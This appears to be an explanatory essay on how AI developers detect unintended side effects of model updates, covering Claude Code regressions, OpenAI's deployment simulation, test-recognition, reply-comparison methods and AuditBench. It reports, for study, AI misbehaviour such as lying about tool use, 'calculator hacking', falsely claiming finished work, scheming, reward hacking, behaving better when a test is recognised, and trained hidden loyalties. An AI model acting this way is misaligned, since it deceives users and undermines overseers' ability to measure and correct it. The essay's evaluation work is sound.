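After complaints, Anthropic investigated by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If the drop was three percentage points, a test of 1,000 questions like those in the earlier table would have caught it 91% of the time. The original tests may therefore have been large enough but covered the wrong tasks.

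One bad score in a large set of evaluations is often a false alarm. That is less likely when two models show the same drop, as they did here, but it's still possible, since both may have answered the same unrepresentative questions. Anthropic didn't need to be certain, because removing one instruction sacrifices very little. A company would want stronger evidence before abandoning months of training.

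Customers noticed the decline well before Anthropic understood it. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case from the previous summer. Users reported worse replies in early August, but the company couldn't readily distinguish their reports from normal variation, and the cause turned out to be three infrastructure bugs.

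Complaint counts are diluted in the same way as thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a company averages 1,000 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 100. A bug that affects 5% of users and doubles their complaints adds only 50 a day. Even if the company knows its usual average exactly, it will need 16 days of data before the increase is twice the standard error. Sorting complaints by the kind of session would reveal the increase much sooner, but only if someone thought to separate the sessions that had been idle for an hour.

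Complaints have one great advantage over ratings, because users can say what is wrong. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find and fix the faults. It has since promised to run a broad test suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to test the effect of each line, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality. More of its staff will also use the exact public version.

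### How much weight should hands-on testing carry?

Staff can notice off-target effects, but the evidence doesn't show that companies should rely on their judgment alone. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o when all its metrics looked good, and OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins immediately. However, Anthropic's staff used Claude Code for weeks without finding its bug, and nobody has published how often testers object to an update that turns out to be fine.

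The missing figure matters because most objections can be wrong even when testers catch most bad updates. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Of 100 updates, they would object to eight bad ones and 27 good ones, so only 23% of their objections would be right. A company that blocked every update its testers disliked would lose many good ones, so OpenAI's decision to follow its metrics instead of its testers was less foolish than it looks in hindsight.

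A better response to such a warning is to turn it into a test. In the earlier example, about 145 prompts per version were enough to detect a ten-point rise in flattery. Hands-on testing is most useful when it shows the company what to measure next. The company can do little with a report that a model "feels off", but if testers can add that it praises bad ideas, someone can write prompts to measure that within days.

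Hands-on testers also miss some effects. A few experts can have only a limited number of conversations, and they rarely use a chatbot as a lonely person does, for hours at a time over many weeks. They are much more likely to notice a change in tone, which affects a large share of replies, than wrong answers about a rare disease.

### Why published cases can't give a success rate

The table shows who noticed each problem first. It might seem to suggest that regression suites and A/B tests hardly ever work.

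| Side effect | Tests before launch | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Suite generally good; A/B test favourable | Expert testers, before launch |
| Goblins in GPT-5.1 | No known test for them | A safety researcher, during a check prompted by users' complaints about tone |
| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | No known test for them | Employees using Codex |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's preachy tone | Not reported | Users, as far as OpenAI's account shows |
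| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | Slight loss, which Anthropic accepted | The suite, before launch; users showed that the loss mattered |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness | Passed | Users |
| Claude Code's instruction to be brief | No regression in the first set | Users' complaints led to an investigation, in which a broader suite found the drop |

These cases are poor evidence of how often testing catches harmful updates, because nearly all of them became public only after the update had got past testing. Suppose two companies each build 100 harmful updates, and one company's suite stops 90 while the other's stops ten. If each company publishes only accounts of faults that reached its users, every published case will be one that the suite missed. The first company will have fewer faults to write about, but outsiders can't infer much from the number of accounts without knowing how many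 updates each company built and how willing it is to admit mistakes.

When checks catch a fault before release, the public usually doesn't hear about it. OpenAI's engineers discarded many candidates for the April 2025 update before any customer saw them, because others scored higher on intelligence and safety. Some of the discarded candidates may have had serious faults. GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because companies rarely shelve a major model publicly on safety grounds, as Free Press Journal notes.

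The table also overstates how well users catch off-target effects, for a similar reason. People complain about things they can see and dislike, such as a preachy tone or a forgetful programming agent. If an update had made ChatGPT slightly worse at advising people about rare diseases, users might never have noticed, and there would be no account of it to include.

To estimate how often its checks catch faults, a company would have to know about the faults in advance. It could plant some in a test version and count how many its checks caught, much as Song and colleagues did with a deliberately worse search engine. It could also run new checks on old mistakes. Anthropic tried this with one bug, giving its automated code reviewer the changes that had caused Claude Code's forgetfulness. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. Anthropic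 didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code when using Opus 4.7.

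## Can comparing two models' outputs reveal changes nobody listed?

A company can only plant faults it has thought of, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought to plant a fault like the goblins. Several newer methods use open-ended comparison instead. Researchers collect replies from the new version, often alongside the old version's replies to the same prompts, and search them for differences without deciding beforehand which ones to look for.

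### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with a model that the company hasn't released yet. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a message from the user, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
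3. Run an automated auditor over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kind to the list of known ones, fix the grader's instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Only the third step can reveal a change nobody listed. The fourth and fifth steps produce a forecast that OpenAI can check. Finalizing the graders beforehand stops the team from adjusting them to fit the results.

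Developers using this method don't have to invent test situations. If one user in the sample told the old chatbot that he had stopped taking his medicine because he felt fine, the imaginary company could see what its friendlier chatbot would say to him. It wouldn't see how he would respond, because the method replays only one reply. In early experiments at OpenAI, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

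The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, leaving out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate speech, invented facts and lying about tool use.

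### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing method for predicting misbehaviour uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The company uses them in its system cards and launch decisions. They cover nine of the 20 categories, so three successive updates give 27 cases for comparing them with the simulation. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

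Part of the gap between the simulation and the challenging prompts comes from one category, extremism. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts in that category, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as a miss all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine.

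Before a release, nobody knows which rates will change a lot, so a developer has to start from the forecasts. By the paper's rounded figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases. Of those 12, it got the direction right in ten, and the real change was at least 1.5-fold in seven. A developer could use such forecasts to decide what to investigate, though some investigations would find little.

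The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
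|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat a much cheaper method, which is to assume that every rate will stay the same. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N real replies show the behaviour, the score is

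−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results didn't support the prediction. The forecast for invented facts did the most damage, and without that category the simulation would have scored slightly better on average. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes "no change" hard to beat. Where the rate did change by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation came closer in eight categories out of 11.

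OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so hindsight could not have influenced the second set. But a company deciding whether to launch would have had only the first set.

### The one new fault it found

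In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do a calculation and behaves as though it had searched the web. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 21 times higher. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have given a much closer estimate.

To find out why some forecasts were so poor, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replay should have reproduced the real rates, but it didn't always, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose because they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves users, and they say they have since fixed the problem. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

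That remaining error arises because people talk to a new model differently. Facebook's tests had a similar problem, because they measured a new ranking on posts written for the old one. Old conversations don't include what people will ask once a chatbot is friendlier or can do something new. OpenAI's figure of 2.5 comes from one fairly ordinary update, and the researchers warn that it may not hold after a big change in what a model can do.

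Calculator hacking is also the method's only discovery. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and a simulation of GPT-5.1's release indicated that the automated auditor would have found it. But the researchers ran the simulation after they knew about the behavior, which was also relatively common. A single success is weak evidence, because an auditor that misses half of all such faults would still have a 50% chance of finding this one.

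The auditor looked only for misalignment. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessors, yet the audit of its real conversations reported no new kind of misbehaviour. The audit was right to leave the goblins out, since a goblin in a metaphor isn't misbehaviour, but its search was narrower than it sounds. OpenAI says the same method could track any property of a model's replies, but someone would have to tell the auditor to report harmless oddities too.

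### Tests that models recognise

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better in a test than with users, and it may partly explain the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox results.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. First, they showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests. It wrongly classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, mostly because the users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

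A test can be recognisable without affecting the model that takes it. The copy relied largely on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. It recognised every run of SWE-Bench, a public programming test, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning while taking it.

The other two measures therefore used the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before acting. In 26.8% of runs that tested for scheming (secretly working against the developers' aims), the model wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming, the researchers' term for reasoning about how someone will oversee or judge the model's work, occurred in 62% of the scheming runs and 76% of runs that tested for reward hacking, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

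This evidence has a gap because GPT-5.2 was tested on replays of its own conversations, in which it had written the earlier replies. Before a real launch, the new model would be continuing conversations that an older model had begun, and it might detect that the earlier replies weren't in its own style.

Newer models seem to suspect very often that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed this or how often the thought changed what it did. Still, the developer can be confident in very few test runs that the model took the situation to be real.

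### Replaying work that uses tools

An agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls, reading files, running programs and sending requests to websites that have since changed. An unreleased model given access to the real systems could do the damage the developers are trying to predict.

OpenAI handles this by having another language model simulate what each tool would have returned. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had used Codex. The simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge, also a language model, then compared one real ending and one simulated ending of the same session and chose which it thought was real. Without the extra materials, the judge chose the simulated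 ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. A replay with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, predicted more misalignment in most categories. The paper doesn't compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so these results show that the simulation can be realistic, but not yet that it accurately forecasts how agents behave.

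### What outsiders can do without private data

Only the developer has its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll both work at OpenAI, so they could check the results against private data.

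The researchers replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with several OpenAI models. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of about three on average, which is good given the conversations' age. In the replays, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use. An outsider with this data could therefore have found this behaviour without OpenAI's help, though no outsider did so in this experiment.

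The method worked much less well for agentic faults, such as falsely claiming to have finished work or lying about tools, with errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of those in the sample consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which often shows whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The increase was largest for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, and the error roughly tripled.

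Sheahan and Carroll also searched for faults without listing them in advance. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising, since Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. One explanation, given by Sheahan and Carroll, is that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. Another possibility is that everyday replies reveal something about how models behave in a crisis. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models.

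### Describing the differences in words

Deployment simulation looks for faults in the new model's replies. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) looks for any difference between the old and new models, good or bad, and then tests whether each difference is real.

The researchers start with a large bank of prompts and group similar ones together. Both versions of the model answer every prompt. For each group, a language model reads about 20 replies from each version and writes a short description of how they differ. To test this hypothesis, the researchers give a second language model the description and a reply to a prompt that wasn't used to write it. The second model isn't told which version wrote the reply, and scores how well it fits the description of the old version from 0 to 100.

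If the description is useful, replies from the old version should get higher scores. The researchers measure this with the AUC, which is the probability that a random reply from the old version scores higher than a random reply from the new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With 135 groups of prompts there are 135 hypotheses to test, and some would pass by luck. The researchers control this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the M hypotheses by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the highest rank i at which

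pᵢ ≤ (i / M) × 0.05.

Every hypothesis up to that rank passes. If only one of the 135 passes, its p-value must be below 0.0004, but if 41 pass, the threshold is about 0.015. On average, no more than about 5% of the hypotheses that pass should be false, or about two out of 41. This suits a search for side effects better than preventing every false alarm, because a developer can easily check two false leads but can't follow up a real effect that the test has excluded.

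Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds real differences by planting some. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a person with a particular trait, such as a love of music or a belief in Buddhism, and compared it with a copy without that instruction. They tried 36 traits, four times each, and ignored prompts about the planted trait. In every run, at least one validated hypothesis named the trait, and on average 65% of the groups of prompts produced one that did. Opposition to gay rights had the lowest rate, 10%, probably because the model tended not to express it even when instructed to.

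That is a good result, but the problem was fairly easy because a direct instruction changes a large share of a model's replies, whereas many side effects of training are faint or appear only in certain situations. The scoring was also generous. It counted a run as a success if even one group of prompts revealed the trait, but a developer wouldn't know which of the 35 descriptions to believe.

The method revealed more when applied to a real change. Pope and colleagues altered ten facts in Llama 3 8B by directly adjusting its weights. One edit, for example, taught the model that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. Such edits are supposed to leave everything else alone, and a standard benchmark of 135 personality traits and opinions showed little change. The benchmark presents statements and records how probable the model makes "Yes" and "No". The average change was only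 about 1.5 percentage points.

They then had both versions answer the same statements freely, in up to 112 tokens (roughly 80 words). On average, 41 of the 135 hypotheses passed. The edited model often treated a statement as an item in a psychological questionnaire, attaching diagnoses and rating scales to it. It also digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. Both habits make some sense in hindsight, since one edit was about Tirana and the edits used a question-and-answer format. The benchmark couldn't record either habit because it used only the first word of each answer.

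The summary of the hypotheses also includes a more worrying change, a greater willingness to justify harm and deception, but the evidence for it is weaker. A hypothesis about the model's attitude to escaping from a sandbox had an AUC of 0.58, whereas one about its clinical tone had 0.73. Each hypothesis also combines several differences, so it may pass validation because of one of them while the others are wrong. A language model wrote the summary from the validated hypotheses, and the researchers didn't test the summary's claims separately.

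The number 41 is also uncertain, since it varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12. When the researchers replaced the model that does the blind scoring with either of two others, the number of validated hypotheses fell by about half, averaged over three banks of prompts. However, the same changes to a model had larger effects under all three scoring models.

Results also depend on the prompts. In another case, researchers had trained a Llama model to forget Harry Potter. When the prompts were statements about personality and opinions, none of the 135 hypotheses passed, so the comparison found no side effects. When the prompts were unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, ten out of 50 passed. According to those ten, the new version more often left blanks or gave vague and incorrect answers.

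Each hypothesis costs about nine cents to write and test, so a set of 135 costs roughly $12. That is cheap enough to use more than one bank of prompts, at least for small models and short replies.

### Looking inside the model, or at the training data

Some researchers look for side effects in a model's internal activity, so they can find ones that don't appear in its outputs. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare this activity in the old and new versions as both process the same general text. They train a separate network to describe the activity as a combination of roughly 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. They then estimate which features the update strengthened or weakened, and have a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it most.

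The paper's main test used three models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about weapons. This training can also damage harmless knowledge of biology or chemistry. The test compared the subjects of the changed features with the subjects in which the models' benchmark scores had fallen, and found 92% to 98% agreement, compared with 47% for subjects chosen at random. The result was poorer for a model with emergent misalignment, though the paper is inconsistent, reporting 68% in its results and 50% in its introduction.

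In one test, harmless fine-tuning had weakened a model's safety training. The researchers' method was 92.9% accurate, no better than GPT-4o, which scored 94.1% by guessing what such training might affect, without seeing any of the model's internal activity. Every test checked the method against side effects that were already known, so it remains unclear how well it would reveal new ones.

A developer would save more time by predicting side effects before training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, feed the planned training examples through the untrained model and average its internal activity at the end of each example. They call this average h. They then ask the model a test question and add a multiple of h to its internal activity, a, while it answers:

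new activity = a + α × h.

This is meant to nudge the model in the direction training would push it. The researchers tried it on data that looked innocent to people and GPT-4o but changed the model's preferences. For instance, one dataset made Qwen3-14B more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. The table gives the share of answers that named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
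|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The panda forecast was close, and the Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed almost all of the effect. The New York City forecast was completely wrong. Even the panda result is hard to interpret, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best one, which a developer couldn't identify before training. The method also can't forecast a change unless someone thinks to ask about the topic, such as pandas.

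### A bug found by accident

The most convincing discovery of an unlisted side effect came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a project with another purpose. The researchers trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit them. They then measured how often an automated investigator could identify each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat and 58% using its best tool, which tries out many openings for the model to continue. The investigator was told there was something to find and was allowed ten guesses per attempt.

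To check their own work, the researchers scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for strange behaviour they had not planted. They repeatedly found that some models, after finishing a reply, invented the user's next message and sometimes reacted to it. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost only in models trained with one method.

The cause was a bug in the data for that method. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so the models learned to write users' messages. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the affected models, the share of flagged replies in the worst one fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

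The researchers also tried to reproduce other side effects suggested by the scan, using about 17,000 more replies, and succeeded less than 1% of the time. Without this check, they might have reported several isolated odd replies as side effects.

They then compared three of the retrained models with the original, examining both their replies and their internal activity. The models kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests, but the comparison showed that they sometimes made up facts without any information to base them on, went off on tangents or included inappropriate content. A suite of only those tests would have recorded the small loss without identifying these problems.

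### Which of the four side effects would these searches find?

Open-ended comparison works best on effects like the friendlier chatbot's habit of comparing problems to gardening. If 10% of the new version's replies contain such a comparison, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. A language model reading them next to 20 replies from the old version could easily notice the habit. In 200 fresh replies from each version, there would then be about 20 gardening comparisons from the new version and none from the old. The same search would work equally well for comparisons to sailing or goblins, because nobody has to name the subject in advance.

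Extra flattery is harder to notice. Among 20 replies from each version, about three from the new version and one from the old would overpraise the user, and a reader could overlook that difference or attribute it to chance. However, the method repeats the comparison for each group of prompts, and flattery is likely to appear in many of them.

Comparing replies can reveal the errors about rare diseases only if the prompts include enough questions on the subject to form a group. The model that compares the replies must also be able to identify the right answers. If it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot, two versions that differ greatly in accuracy will look equally good.

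Pope and colleagues' method would almost certainly miss the dangerous advice, which appears in one of every 100,000 conversations. Reading 20 replies from each of 135 groups gives a 2.7% chance of seeing at least one example. Deployment simulation can do better because it replays so many conversations, but by the 3/p rule it would need 300,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and the auditor would then have to recognise that case as something new. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and the company still uses red teams and targeted tests for rare, severe harms.

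Graders may also become less reliable as models change. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on reading a model's reasoning to tell whether it knew a statement was false. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. If a model stops writing out its reasons, a grader might count fewer lies even though the model is no more honest.

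Even when a search succeeds, people still have to decide what to do about the results. Williams and colleagues' simulation forecast hateful replies at rates of 14 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25 for GPT-5.4. That gives a company a clear warning, but the company still has to decide whether a more capable model justifies the increase. Pope and colleagues' method leaves even more to judgment, because it measures how reliably a difference separates two versions but doesn't measure whether the difference matters. In a list sorted by that measure, the gardening comparisons would rank well above a slight new tolerance for deception.
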